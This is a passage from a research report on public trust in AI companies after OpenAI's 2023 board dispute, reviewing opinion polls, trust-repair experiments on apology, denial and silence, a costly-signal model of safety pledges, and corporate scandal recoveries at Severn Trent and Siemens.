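Unlike these surveys, the Axios Harris Poll 100 can separate OpenAI from its competitors. Each year the Harris Poll asks a national sample to name the companies with the best and worst reputations, and uses the answers to list the 100 most visible. Other respondents, about 325 per company, then rate companies they know on several aspects of reputation, such as trust, ethics and product quality. Harris combines the ratings into a score for each company. The score covers more than trust, so a company can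 do well because people admire its products.

The Harris ratings are well timed for studying the dispute. Harris collected them on 13–28 March 2023 (Axios, 2023) and 6–18 March 2024 (Axios, 2024). The second round began less than four months after Altman's return.

On 23 May 2024, Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024) reported that OpenAI's score in the Harris poll had fallen by 5.8 points in a year, to 71.8, one of the biggest drops on the list. It then mentioned the boardroom battle. This drop would be the best evidence that the dispute hurt OpenAI, but the company appears to have had no published score for 2023. Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024), published the next day, described OpenAI as making its debut on the list that year, at number 68. Axios' 2023 article on the previous poll also ended with the reporter Ina Fried looking forward to seeing how companies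 such as OpenAI would do in future surveys, which suggests that it had not yet appeared. Harris may have had an earlier score that it did not publish, or the reported drop may be a mistake. The gap between Alphabet's and OpenAI's scores in 2024 was also exactly 5.8 points, though that could be a coincidence.

If the fall did happen, OpenAI lost about four and a half points more than the average company in a year when reputations were falling across American business. The Harris Poll's *America This Week* (2024) reported that 71% of the companies on both lists had lost at least half a point and that the average score had dropped from 74.1 to 72.8, which Harris attributed to anger over prices. OpenAI's loss would be noticeable, but Harris could not separate the effect of the dispute from that of the other things people heard about the company that year.

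Two years later OpenAI was still 68th. Harris changed its scoring model for 2026, but Axios (2026) reported that the change moved the average score by only 0.1 points. Although the ranking held steady, the gap between the two parties' ratings of the company grew from one point to 12 over the same two years. There may be only a hundred or so raters from each party among the 325, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but a change that large is probably real. The gap also widened too late to be a reaction to the dispute, since the two parties rated the company about equally in March 2024, soon after the dismissal.

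Anthropic entered the Harris poll for the first time in 2026, in 15th place and with a one-point party gap. Its ratings came from people who had heard of it, and most Americans have no view of it. In Morning Consult's interviews from March and April 2026, 73% of adults had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic, against 44% for OpenAI. The companies' net trust scores were closer than the Harris rankings would suggest. Anthropic's was +8 (17% trusted it and 9% distrusted it), and OpenAI's was +9 (32% and 23%). Among people with an opinion, 65% trusted Anthropic and 58% trusted OpenAI.

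### Whether one company's trouble marks the others

A scandal at one company can lower trust in its competitors if people think it reflects the whole industry, or help them if customers look for a better company. Microsoft is a useful test for the 2023 dispute because it was OpenAI's biggest backer and offered Altman a job during it. Its Harris score fell 2.2 points, from 79.7 in 2023 to 77.5 in 2024, while the average company's fell 1.3, which is weak evidence of any spillover. Axios interpreted the gap between Microsoft, in 18th place, and OpenAI, in 68th, to mean that the public saw them as quite different companies.

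The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that campaigns for AI regulation, found the same separation. In a 2024 poll that AIPI published after the break-up of an OpenAI safety team, 52% of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of OpenAI, while 54% had a favourable one of Microsoft and 61% of Google. Microsoft and Google have been well known for decades, though, and an old reputation may protect a company from a new partner's troubles. Anthropic and other young companies have less of a reputation to protect them. AIPI's *New Poll*, conducted on 29 and 30 November 2023, reports that most respondents thought the dispute itself increased the need to regulate AI. That gives some idea of how people reacted, but AIPI did not ask the question before the dispute, and people can want an industry regulated without having lost trust in it.

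More recently, AI brands have moved in different directions. Between April 2025 and April 2026 Morning Consult found that net trust rose by 6 points for Google's Gemini and 1.4 for Anthropic. It fell by 2.2 for OpenAI, 5 for Meta AI, 5.4 for Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and 5.5 for Musk's xAI. If every company paid for its competitors' mistakes, Gemini could not have gained so much while most of the others lost. (A common loss may still be hidden in these figures, since Gemini might otherwise have gained more.)

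*Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in the CNBC poll of Americans aged 18 to 34, a majority distrusted each of the nine executives listed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%, and Alex Karp of the data company Palantir was the most distrusted, at 81%. Nearly equal shares distrusted Mark Zuckerberg (71%), Musk (70%) and Altman (69%), so many respondents may have been judging AI bosses as a type.

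More than half of Americans have no opinion of Altman. In April 2026, only weeks after the *New Yorker* article appeared, Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) found that 31% of 2,000 adults were not familiar with him and another 24% felt neither favourable nor unfavourable. 28% had an unfavourable opinion of him, and only 18% a favourable one. Questions about leaders in general, such as YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), from 13 November, can't show whether Altman damaged trust in the others, because they ask for a single rating of Altman, Amodei and everyone else.

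### Jobs, chatbots and party politics

Gallup, Pew and Harris all use repeated cross-sections, putting the same question to a new sample each time. This method tracks the level of opinion well, but it is poor at isolating the effect of one event, because any change between two surveys also reflects everything else that happened in between. Three other causes overlap with the governance crises, and each probably had a larger effect.

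Fear of job losses is the best documented of the other possible causes. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79% between Gallup's 2025 and 2026 surveys, and from 62% to 75% among adults under 30. Trust in businesses fell by ten points in the same age group over the same year. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) found a similar rise over two years, from 64% to 71%, in the share expecting AI to leave fewer jobs over the next two decades. Young people looking for a first job could distrust companies that might automate it without knowing about any governance crisis. However, Gallup's published figures do not show whether the people who grew more worried about work were the ones who lost trust.

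Laughlin points out that the fall in trust, which began in late 2025, also coincided with news of layoffs blamed on AI, mental-health and privacy incidents involving leading chatbots, and the spread of deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings of people). These stories involve products that people use, and are much easier to follow than an argument about whether a chief executive was candid with his board.

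Large shifts in trust among Democrats and Republicans can offset each other and leave the national average unchanged. The Harris Poll (2026) attributes the growing partisan gap partly to the Trump administration's embrace of AI, which made Republicans friendlier to the companies, and partly to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated power. Morning Consult also found a widening gap: Democrats' net trust in AI brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. In Gallup's polling, however, trust fell more among Republicans than any other political group, though they remained the most trusting. Sampling error may explain the difference, or Republicans may view AI brands more favorably than the ordinary businesses that use AI.

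Americans' unease is not typical of the world, either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Morning Consult found that between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT rose by 11 points in Indonesia, 9.9 in India and 4.6 in Britain, but fell by 1.4 in the United States. If doubts about OpenAI's board and chief executive were driving opinion, trust in its main product should have fallen more widely, though people abroad may have heard less about the quarrel. Rising trust in ChatGPT also doesn't mean that people like AI companies. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that three in five people in Britain are not fans of them.

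### What a panel survey would add

Gallup's two-point rise from 2023 to 2024 is a net figure. Two people in a hundred might have gained trust while nobody lost any, or twelve might have gained it while ten lost it. In the second case, the dispute might have led a tenth of the country to lose trust in businesses while something else, perhaps a year of using ChatGPT, won over slightly more people. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a cross-sectional survey, but they could with a panel survey, which returns to the same people.

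A useful panel would have measured trust in OpenAI and Google shortly before 17 November 2023 and again in early December, and asked at the second interview whether people had heard about Altman's dismissal. Suppose trust in OpenAI fell from 40% to 30% among those who had heard, and from 25% to 24% among those who had not. The dispute would then be the most likely reason for the extra nine-point fall in the first group. But people who follow technology news differ from people who don't, and may have been reacting to other stories. Checking whether their trust in Google had also fallen would help to rule that out. Panels also lose members over time, and being asked about AI companies repeatedly may make people pay more attention to them.

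Some of the data for such a study may already exist. Pew's 2026 respondents all belong to its American Trends Panel, a standing pool of respondents (SSRS, 2026), and Gallup has its own pool. The published results treat each year as a separate sample, but some of the same people probably answered in both 2023 and 2024. Anyone with access to the individual answers could match them and count how many people changed their views in each direction. But without a question about the dispute, they would still have to guess which members had heard of it. Daily tracking like Morning Consult's would date a drop more precisely, and one that began on 17 November and affected only OpenAI would be hard to attribute to jobs or party politics, but the industry trend in Laughlin's report begins in January 2025, more than a year too late.

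## Which responses repair trust in experiments?

Opinion surveys could not separate the effect of the 2023 board dispute from that of other events around the same time. Experimenters avoid this problem by staging the breach of trust themselves. They show people an accusation, choose at random how the accused person replies, and compare how much people trust that person afterwards. The management researchers Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin, Cecily Cooper and Kurt Dirks ran many of the best-known experiments, most of which concern one accused person rather than a company.

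### Apology and denial

Kim and colleagues filmed four versions of their job interview with the accused tax accountant. The accusation was either ignorance or fraud, and she either apologised or denied it. She took responsibility in the apology and said it would not happen again, while in the denial she blamed the accusation on office politics at her old firm. They randomly assigned the versions among 200 business students, who played the manager deciding whether to hire her and rated her on seven-point scales.

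Whether an apology or a denial worked better depended on the charge. When she was accused of ignorance, students who saw her apologise rated her integrity at 5.3, against 4.3 for those who saw her deny it. When she was accused of fraud, the ratings were 2.7 after an apology and 4.4 after a denial, a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Students' willingness to hire her followed the same pattern with smaller gaps, about 0.2 standard deviations for ignorance and 0.6 for fraud.

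An apology admits guilt and promises improvement. People judge character more harshly after one fraud than they judge skill after one mistake, so the promise can outweigh the admission after a mistake but not after a fraud.

The researchers' pilot study allows a rough estimate of how much trust each reply won back. Students rated the applicant's integrity at 5.1 before the fraud charge and 2.1 after it. If the main group started from the same levels, her denial recovered about three quarters of the loss and her apology only a fifth. After the charge of ignorance, her apology fully restored her integrity rating, but her competence rating regained less than two thirds of its loss, only slightly more than when she denied the charge. The students seem to have thought her more honest for admitting the mistake, but no better at tax. An AI company that apologises for a botched release might earn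 credit for candour without persuading people that the next release will go better.

In *When More Blame Is Better Than Less* (2006), the same four researchers varied how much blame the applicant accepted when she apologised. The apology worked better if she took all the blame after a competence violation, but put some of it on others after an integrity violation, presumably because an act done under pressure is weaker evidence of bad character.

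In a second experiment in the 2004 paper, 444 students watched the interview and then read a ruling from the state accountancy board that the applicant was guilty or innocent. When she was found guilty of fraud, students rated her integrity almost the same whether she had lied about it (2.7) or confessed (2.6). They were less willing to hire her if she had lied (2.8) than if she had confessed (4.1). On most measures, though, lying did her little harm, and the researchers warned that this gives guilty people a reason to lie.

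An executive accused of dishonesty has a strong motive to deny the charge whether or not he is guilty, so outsiders learn very little from a bare denial. Altman testified that he was "not trying to deceive the board," which a chief executive would say whether or not he was honest.

Denial can work for companies too. Fuoli et al. (2017) found that after an integrity violation, a company regained more trust by denying it than by apologising, even when the evidence of guilt was strong. *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery* compared six company responses to a breach and found that apology and denial were the most effective with customers.

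### Refusing to comment

OpenAI's directors neither apologised for dismissing Altman nor explained it. Ferrin and colleagues ran two experiments on this kind of silence. In the first, 102 graduate business students watched a new version of the job interview. Some saw the applicant decline to confirm or deny the accusation, saying the details should stay between her and her former firm.

The second experiment was closer to a crisis at an AI company. In Singapore, 241 business students watched staged television news about Jack Whitfield, the fictional chief executive of a technology company in financial trouble. He asked staff to take pay cuts averaging 10% and promised to give up preferred stock worth about 10% of his own pay. A newspaper article then reported, citing anonymous sources, that he had received the stock in full because his contract did not let the company take it back. The versions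 differed in whether he had known this when he made the promise. He either admitted receiving the stock and expressed deep regret, denied receiving it, or refused to confirm or deny it because of legal issues.

The table gives the average integrity rating, out of seven, for each combination of charge and reply.

| Experiment | Charge | Apology | Denial | Refusal to comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
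| Job interview, Kim and colleagues | Ignorance | 5.3 | 4.3 | not tested |
| | Fraud | 2.7 | 4.4 | not tested |
| Job interview, Ferrin and colleagues | Ignorance | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| | Fraud | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Chief executive, Ferrin and colleagues | Ignorance | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| | Knowingly false promise | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

Refusing to comment never produced the highest rating. It hurt Whitfield most when he was accused of an honest mistake, where he was rated 1.1 points (0.88 standard deviations) lower than when he apologized. When he was accused of lying, a refusal scored between an apology and a denial, and its difference from a denial was small enough to be chance. Students rated the refusal's legitimacy slightly above the midpoint (median 4.33), but they trusted him no more for it.

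Ferrin and colleagues explain this with work by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who found that people tend to believe a claim as soon as they understand it, and reject it only later, if they have the time and motivation. Someone who hears an accusation therefore tends to believe it at first. A denial gives them a reason to drop the belief, and an apology for a mistake gives them a reason to expect better, but a refusal to comment gives them neither.

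The experiments differ from the OpenAI case because the accused person kept silent in them, while at OpenAI the accusers did. By the same logic, people who heard the directors' charge against Altman would tend to believe it until someone gave them a reason not to. Most employees nonetheless backed Altman within three days, but they knew him, while the students had never heard of Whitfield. The directors were also accused of bungling the dismissal. If the public saw that as incompetence, silence was probably the directors' worst choice and a frank apology their best.

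### Why lies do more lasting damage

In Whitfield's case the nature of the charge mattered much more than his reply. His integrity rating was 2.8 after his best reply to the charge of lying, lower than the 3.6 after his worst reply to the charge of ignorance. Partial eta squared, the share of variation in people's answers that a factor accounts for after setting aside variation due to other factors, was 0.36 for the type of charge and 0.04 for the match between charge and reply. A company that picks the ideal response to an accusation of dishonesty may still end up less trusted than one that responds badly to an accusation of error.

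The students risked no money when they gave these ratings. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) put money at stake in a seven-round game with 262 participants. In each round, a player could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. If passed, the money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers measured trust by whether players passed the money. The partner was not real, and the researchers had scripted him to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five.

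Before the first two rounds, half the players received messages promising to return $12, so their partner lied to them as well as cheating them. Before the third round, some players received a promise to always return $9, some an apology, some both, and some no message. Neither the promise nor the apology cost the partner anything or bound him.

- **Fair conduct** restored most of the trust among players who had been cheated without being lied to, even if their partner sent no message at all.
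- **A promise** sped up this recovery. Without earlier lies, it raised the share of players passing their money in the third round by 58 percentage points. By the sixth round the advantage had shrunk to 7 points, because fair conduct had by then won over most of the other players.
- **An apology** alone raised passing by 6 points in the third round, which could be chance.
- **Earlier lies** had a lasting effect. In the sixth round, after three fair returns in a row, players who had been lied to were still 36 points less likely to pass than players who had only been cheated. (Neither group had received a message before the third round.)

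Lies also weakened the promise. In the third round, its effect was 51 points smaller for players who had been lied to, raising their willingness to pass by only about 7 points. This is a second reason dishonesty is harder to repair than error, besides the weight people give to a single dishonest act. Words can still help win back trust after an honest mistake, but they are less effective after a lie. Schweitzer and his co-authors add that a lie makes the bad act look deliberate.

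In one experiment, researchers concluded that trust damaged by deception never fully recovers, which is stronger than their evidence supports. The game lasted seven rounds, and "never" comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the last round. The projected long-run gap is 37 points, with a margin of error of about 33 points either way. The safer conclusion is that a few rounds of good behaviour did not repair the damage.

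The apology may have failed in this game because the partner said only that he was sorry and had "really screwed up", and offered no explanation, promise or money. The applicant in the job interview had also promised that it would not happen again. Rhodes, Yamaguchi and Clarke (2025) analysed 38 real corporate apologies and surveyed 298 Americans. They found that a basic statement of contrition restored less trust than an apology that also mentioned improvements to pursue or harms to prevent.

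### Penance and monitoring

A company can also take action as well as make statements. In *Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression* (2011), Dirks, Kim and colleagues ran four experiments on penance, such as accepting a punishment or paying compensation, and regulation, meaning rules or supervision that make a repeat less likely. According to *Regaining trust after a transgression* (2011), a University of Southern California news release, participants in two of the experiments played a money game with a virtual partner who at a set point kept everything the pair had earned. In the other two, they judged a chief executive much like Whitfield, who broke a promise to give up his dividends.

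Penance, regulation and apologies could all restore trust, but only to the extent that participants thought the offender was sorry. Signs of repentance were more informative after a lapse of competence than after a lapse of integrity. Even a large sacrifice may therefore do little to restore trust if people think the offender had no choice. In the news release, Kim gave the example of Anthony Weiner, the American congressman who resigned over a sexting scandal. Kim argued that his resignation would not restore trust because people thought he had been forced out, but that it might have helped if he had seemed to be punishing himself.

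Nakayachi and Watabe (2005), in *Restoring Trustworthiness After Adverse Events*, tested "hostage posting", in which a company submits to monitoring and agrees to a penalty if it fails again. People found a company more trustworthy when it volunteered for this, but not when someone else imposed it. *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (2020) offers an explanation. When an offender volunteers an apology, compensation or a structural change, the victim may conclude that whatever caused the offence is unlikely to recur.

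An AI developer that accepts an inspector only after a regulator orders it to should therefore expect little credit, even if the inspector makes its products safer.

### When a promise is worth believing

Economists have a general account of why a voluntary commitment can carry information. An act is a costly signal if a party intending to misbehave would find it too expensive to copy. Suppose an AI company promises not to release any model that fails its published safety tests, and signs a contract to pay a penalty of 100 whenever someone catches it breaking the promise. The promise brings in customers worth 20. An honest company breaks it 5% of the time, by accident. A dishonest company breaks it 50% of the time. If outsiders catch every breach, the expected gains from promising are:

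Honest company: 20 − 0.05 × 100 = +15

Dishonest company: 20 − 0.50 × 100 = −30

Only the honest company gains by promising, so customers who see the promise can infer that the company is honest. They need to know only the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught. If an apology carries no penalty, both companies gain 20 by apologising. Both will therefore apologise, so customers cannot tell from the apology which company is honest.

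The result depends heavily on detection. If outsiders catch only three breaches in ten, the dishonest company's expected penalty falls from 50 to 15, and it now gains 5 by promising. In this example, the signal stops working once the chance of detection drops below 40%. A higher penalty could restore it, but at three breaches in ten the penalty would have to exceed about 133. For an AI developer, the chance of detection may be very low, since a skipped test leaves no trace in the finished product.

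A dishonest company could also make the promise and then behave better for fear of the penalty. If it cut its breaches from 50% to 15%, it would gain 5 from the promise, minus whatever it gave up by behaving better. The public would be safer, but customers could no longer take the promise as evidence of good character. Imposed monitoring earns a company so little trust for the same reason. If a regulator makes both companies accept the penalty, customers can't tell them apart by their acceptance.

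OpenAI stated no penalty for breaking its 2023 pledge to give a fifth of its secured computing power to safety research, and outsiders could not measure whether the company was keeping it. A company that did not intend to keep such a pledge could have made it just as easily. To make the pledge a costly signal, OpenAI would have needed something like a large sum held by a third party, to be forfeited if an inspector found that the computing power had gone elsewhere.

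The laboratory results do not fully fit this model, which predicts that sensible people will ignore an apology that requires no sacrifice. The apologising tax accountant did regain some trust. People respond to what looks like remorse, and a good performance may be enough. Experiments can therefore identify what raises trust without showing whether the offender deserves it.

### How far the results apply to AI developers

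Most participants in these experiments were business students judging invented people. Ferrin and colleagues found similar patterns among American graduate students, who were 28 on average and had six years of work experience, and Singaporean undergraduates, who were 21 on average. The main result also held when the person being judged was a chief executive instead of a job applicant. The findings are therefore less likely to depend on one scenario or one country, but no one in either group had suffered a real loss.

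The students also paid attention. In Whitfield's case, more than nine in ten correctly answered each comprehension question about the accusation and his reply. Outside the laboratory, more than half of Americans had no opinion of Altman in April 2026. If a company's apology raised trust by one point on a seven-point scale, but only a tenth of the public heard it, the national average would rise by a tenth of a point. Pollsters would struggle to detect so small a change, so a response that works in an experiment could have no visible effect in surveys.

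Kim and colleagues studied first impressions of a stranger, so their results apply better to the general public than to employees or long-standing business customers. They note that in earlier cooperation games, admitting fault worked better than denial after short interactions, but denial could work better after longer ones.

Participants in the experiments were always told what kind of offence they were judging. In the article about Whitfield, his critics and defenders agreed on whether the error would reflect on his integrity or his competence. At OpenAI this was in dispute, so the finding that it helps to apologise for errors and deny dishonesty gives the company no clear guidance. It does give the company a reason to influence how the offence is labelled, since Kim and colleagues warned that the label may decide whether people trust the offender again.

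A public apology from a powerful person may also work less well than a private one. Szanton et al. (2025) note that people suspect those who apologise in public of protecting their image. They cite research on apologies for sexual misconduct after the #MeToo movement, in which even the best apologies received slightly negative ratings. A replication with 1,075 Australians, listed in FORRT's *Apologies demanded yet devalued*, found no evidence that political apologies count for less because they have become common, which is one possible explanation for these poor results.

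The experiments were also much shorter than the dispute over Altman's honesty, in which new evidence was still emerging in 2026. Participants gave their ratings within minutes of the reply, or over a game that fitted into a 90-minute session. In the second tax-return experiment, an official board settled the facts at once.

Perhaps the most important difference is that players in the money game got feedback that outsiders rarely get about an AI developer's safety work. After every round, players learned what their partner had returned, or would have returned if they had trusted him. Schweitzer and his co-authors acknowledge that this made recovery easier than it would often be in life, where people who feel cheated may leave and never learn whether the other party has changed. The most dependable way to regain trust in the game was to behave well repeatedly, but an AI developer could do that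 for years without the public being able to tell.

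## How have companies in other industries regained trust after scandals?

After a scandal breaks, a company may apologise, pay fines, replace its directors and rewrite its rules over several years, while prosecutors and journalists keep finding out more. Researchers have mostly studied these recoveries one company at a time. Their case studies describe well how a recovery unfolded but are weak evidence of what caused it, because researchers can't compare the company with an identical one that did nothing. Most also measure trust indirectly, from newspaper coverage or business results.

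### The four stages of a response

Gillespie and Dietz wrote about employees' trust in organisations whose failures are serious enough to threaten their legitimacy. They divided an organisation's response to such a failure into four stages.

1. Immediate response: managers acknowledge the failure, express regret, announce an investigation and stop any harm that is still going on.
2. Diagnosis: investigators work out what caused the failure. They look beyond the people most directly involved to the organisation's leadership, culture, strategy and procedures.
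3. Reform: the organisation apologises and pays compensation if it was responsible, and corrects the faults that the investigators found.
4. Evaluation: managers check whether the reforms are working and act on the results. Gillespie and Dietz thought trust could return without this stage, but managers would not know which problems remained.

Dietz and Gillespie advised managers to make their immediate response within 24 to 72 hours, but suggested that an apology might wait until investigators know who was responsible. Employees left without an explanation rely on rumour, but a hasty one can blame the wrong people. Early explanations of the 2005 fire at BP's Texas City refinery blamed individual workers, but the official investigation also found management lapses, poor maintenance and inadequate training.

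The reforms should both make bad conduct harder, through rules, monitoring and punishment, and give people positive reasons for trust, such as compensation or kept promises. Gillespie and Dietz predicted that constraints would matter more after a breach of integrity, because a dishonest organisation can also appear honest. They also expected one contradictory signal to undo much of the progress. For example, ethics training will not persuade staff if their bonuses still depend on hitting targets by any means.

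Sim Sitkin and Nancy Roth had argued almost the opposite in 1993. In their view, formal rules can repair trust after a failure of competence, but not when people think an organisation has the wrong values. Gillespie and Dietz built their framework from earlier research and accounts of past failures but did not test it, so their work did not settle the disagreement.

### Six mechanisms and their limits

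Bachmann and colleagues classified remedies by how they are supposed to work. They identified six mechanisms, each with a serious limit.

- Shared explanation: people come to agree on what happened and why, often through an investigation. But the parties have reasons to slant the story, and an inquiry can uncover worse conduct than anyone expected. A company can also blame a few well-known people and leave the underlying problem alone.
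- Apology and penance: the offender admits fault, accepts punishment and compensates the victims. Outsiders can't easily tell remorse from a performance, and the punishment may hardly hurt. Fred Goodwin, who ran the Royal Bank of Scotland before its £45 billion bailout, lost his knighthood but kept a pension of £342,500 a year.
- Formal control: laws, company rules and penalties make a repeat less likely. An international industry can threaten to move somewhere with weaker laws, and strict internal rules can suggest to staff that managers distrust them.
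- Ethical culture: leaders change what staff regard as normal. This is slow, and the leaders may themselves be the problem. Professional cycling had clear rules against doping, but many riders broke them, partly because they believed that everyone else did.
- Transparency: the company discloses how it makes decisions and how well it performs. People still have to trust it to include the bad news, so disclosure partly depends on the trust it is meant to restore.
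- Trust transference: a respected outsider vouches for the company. The outsider must be willing, and may lose its own good name instead.

These mechanisms overlap. A public inquiry, for example, can explain what went wrong, force disclosure and make the reforms more credible. Bachmann and colleagues concluded that no single mechanism is enough, but they did not know which combinations work best, or whether the best combination is the same for every company.

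### Severn Trent Water

Severn Trent Water has a regional monopoly in England, so its customers cannot switch suppliers. The regulator, Ofwat, relies on the company's own performance figures to set its prices because Ofwat lacks the resources to audit them. Outsiders similarly depend on AI developers' own safety results.

Some of Severn Trent's figures from 2000 to 2005 were false. *Organizational Reintegration and Trust Repair After an Integrity Violation* (Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey, 2014) describes an employee who warned his boss in 2002 that meeting the targets would mean being "economical with the truth". His boss signed off the figures anyway. In 2004 another employee used the company's whistleblowing procedure to report orders to manipulate data on leaks and unpaid bills.

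The directors publicly denied the allegations. They had the company's auditors, who had just approved its accounts, investigate. Senior managers repeatedly reworked the auditors' report, and Ofwat received an edited summary that left out key documents. (OpenAI also published only a summary of its 2024 review, though nobody has shown that it misrepresented the lawyers' findings.) The whistleblower faced a disciplinary hearing led by one of the managers he had accused. He took his evidence to a newspaper, which in November 2004 accused the company of a £75 million fraud.

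In the laboratory, participants often trusted people who denied dishonesty more than people who admitted it. But Severn Trent's denial failed because an insider had evidence against it and a reason to publish the evidence.

A new chairman, chief executive and managing director took over in February 2005. A year later they learned that the customer relations department had also been falsifying figures. They agreed with Ofwat on the terms of an internal investigation and promised to disclose everything it found. A long-serving manager, whom staff saw as independent of the board, led the investigation, and outside assessors checked his team's work. The team found a document with instructions for distorting the figures and for swapping staff's working manuals for official ones if an inspector came. The company immediately gave the document to Ofwat.

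In 2006, Ofwat ordered Severn Trent to cut customers' bills by £42 million, and in 2008 it fined the company £35.8 million, or 3% of its turnover. A criminal court then fined it £2 million, half of what it would have imposed had the company not cooperated and pleaded guilty early. Bachmann and colleagues report over £2.5 million in fines, which greatly understates the total. The company did not appeal, and it volunteered £10.6 million in refunds to households.

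The new board could be open more easily because its members were apologising for what other people had done. It repeatedly blamed the previous management for the deception in its statements, and former executives were still insisting in 2008 that they would have fought the charges. Gillespie and colleagues concluded that replacing leaders helps a company recover from an integrity breach. It probably did help at Severn Trent, but comparing the two boards doesn't isolate the effect of new leadership, because the second board took over a scandal that was already public and so had much less to gain from denial.

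The new managers also tried to change the company's culture. In 2006 they toured its sites, meeting about 50 employees at a time, and told them plainly that the company was guilty. The chief executive asked whether anyone could honestly say they always followed procedures exactly, and nobody could. The board adopted 20 performance measures that linked each director's work to the company's results and values. The effect on staff is unclear. The company's own measure of employee motivation rose from 77% to 83% in 2008–09, then fell to 74% the next year.

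Gillespie and colleagues judged the recovery mainly by performance rather than surveys of trust. Severn Trent was in the top quarter of the industry on three of the nine indicators that allowed a comparison during the scandal, and on eight in the two years afterwards. Its customer service score rose from 4 out of 38 in 2006–07 to 38 two years later. Judges from consumer groups, the industry and the trade press named it Utility of the Year in 2009.

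These are better signs of competence than of honesty, because the company had also scored 38 in 2004–05, using misleading data. Many of the later figures also came from its annual reports, so they are only as reliable as its new controls. The researchers interviewed five senior managers and a union official, but no customers. However, Ofwat let the company investigate its own customer relations department, which is some evidence that Ofwat, which it had deceived, trusted it again.

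Reforming one part of the company evidently did not reform the rest. Within a few years, inspectors found fabricated results at a separate laboratory business owned by the same parent company. The group cooperated quickly and agreed in 2012 to sell the business.

### Siemens

Siemens had a good reputation for fighting corruption before its scandal, and in 2005 an ethical-investment research group called its anti-corruption programme a model of best practice. In November 2006 German police and prosecutors raided its headquarters. They uncovered more than €2.3 billion in suspicious payments and found that Siemens had been bribing officials for over three decades. Most of the managers involved knew this was illegal but thought they were being loyal to the company.

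A Munich court fined Siemens €201 million over bribery in 2007. The next year, Siemens agreed to pay a $450 million fine in the United States and give up $350 million in profits. Bachmann and colleagues put its total fines at over €1 billion, and with back taxes and professional fees the scandal cost about $2.5 billion. The chairman and chief executive denied knowing about the bribes but resigned in 2007. The new chief executive, Peter Löscher, came from outside the company.

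Siemens also promised $100 million over 15 years to nonprofit organisations that fight corruption. Bachmann and colleagues call this voluntary, but the promise was part of a settlement with the World Bank, so it is weaker evidence of the company's motives than a spontaneous gift would have been.

Eberl, Geiger and Aßländer (2015), in *Repairing Trust in an Organization after Integrity Violations*, counted 43 measures that Siemens took against corruption. Thirteen changed its rules and nine added monitoring. The works council, which represents staff, called the ten pages of new rules on gifts and invitations "totally impracticable". A newspaper asked whether employees could still drink coffee with a business partner without arousing suspicion. About half of the later rule changes simplified or relaxed earlier rules, and in 2010 Siemens made a former salesman its head of compliance to make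 the rules more practical.

To measure trust, the researchers selected 458 newspaper articles about the scandal and coded comments about Siemens as positive or negative. They separated employees' comments from those of outsiders, such as shareholders' representatives, anti-corruption campaigners and journalists. They also interviewed four current or former employees and the journalist who led the investigation at the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

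Outsiders' comments became more trusting during 2008, though distrustful ones continued until the end of that year. Employees' distrustful comments disappeared from the newspapers after mid-2008, but clearly trusting ones remained rare and came mostly from senior managers. The disappearance of employees' distrustful comments might mean only that reporters had lost interest.

Eberl and colleagues credited the stricter rules with restoring outsiders' trust. The timing fits, but in the same period Siemens replaced its leaders, disciplined about 500 employees and settled the main legal cases, any of which could have reassured shareholders. Newspaper comments are also weak evidence of the views of people whom reporters did not quote, including most of Siemens's customers.

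The results partly support both sides of the argument about rules. Outsiders seem to have responded well to constraints after a clear breach of integrity, as Gillespie and Dietz predicted. Among employees, rules alone did not restore trust, which is closer to Sitkin and Roth's view. Eberl and colleagues explain that no rule can cover every situation, so staff sometimes need to depart from a rule's wording to serve its purpose, and they need a shared sense of when that is acceptable. An AI developer that required approval for every small experiment might impress outsiders while teaching its researchers to work around the system.

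### Borrowing trust from others

Siemens also hired Michael Hershman, a co-founder of the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, to advise its board. Bachmann and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to transfer the public's trust in him to the company. It may have worked, but they cite no data on whether people knew about his role or trusted Siemens more because of it.

Audits by Britain's four largest accounting firms gave no warning of the 2008 financial crisis. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee later investigated the firms' dominance and whether traditional audits still met society's needs, and published its report, *Auditors*, in 2011. In *Can Audit (Still) Be Trusted?* (2015), Mueller, Carter and Whittle analysed the committee's public exchanges with the heads of the four firms. They argued that the inquiry helped restore the industry's legitimacy through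 trust transference, in which some of the trust that people placed in the committee's impartial members passed to the auditors.

This is odd, because the committee decided that the audit system was untrustworthy and needed a major overhaul. People may accept a criticised industry if they believe someone independent will make it change. But Mueller and colleagues studied testimony, not public opinion, so their claim that trust was repaired is an interpretation. Bachmann and colleagues acknowledged that the verdict may have lowered trust until the reforms arrived. The recovery was also incomplete. In 2018 the construction company Carillion collapsed after KPMG, one of the four firms, had given it clean audits for years, and Parliament began examining auditors again.

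Bank deposits in Russia are a more direct measure of trust, because savers had money to lose. Many had become wary of commercial banks after early experiences of fraud. Spicer and Okhmatovskiy's *Trust in the State and Participation in the Russian Bank Deposit Market* considers two ways the state could win them back, by regulating banks or by owning one. Their survey linked deposits in private banks to trust in government regulation, and deposits in the state-owned bank to trust in that bank, which in turn depended on trust in Russia's president. Bachmann and colleagues report that state ownership predicted the recovery of trust beyond what regulation predicted. Savers apparently thought a government could drop its regulations more easily than give up a bank.

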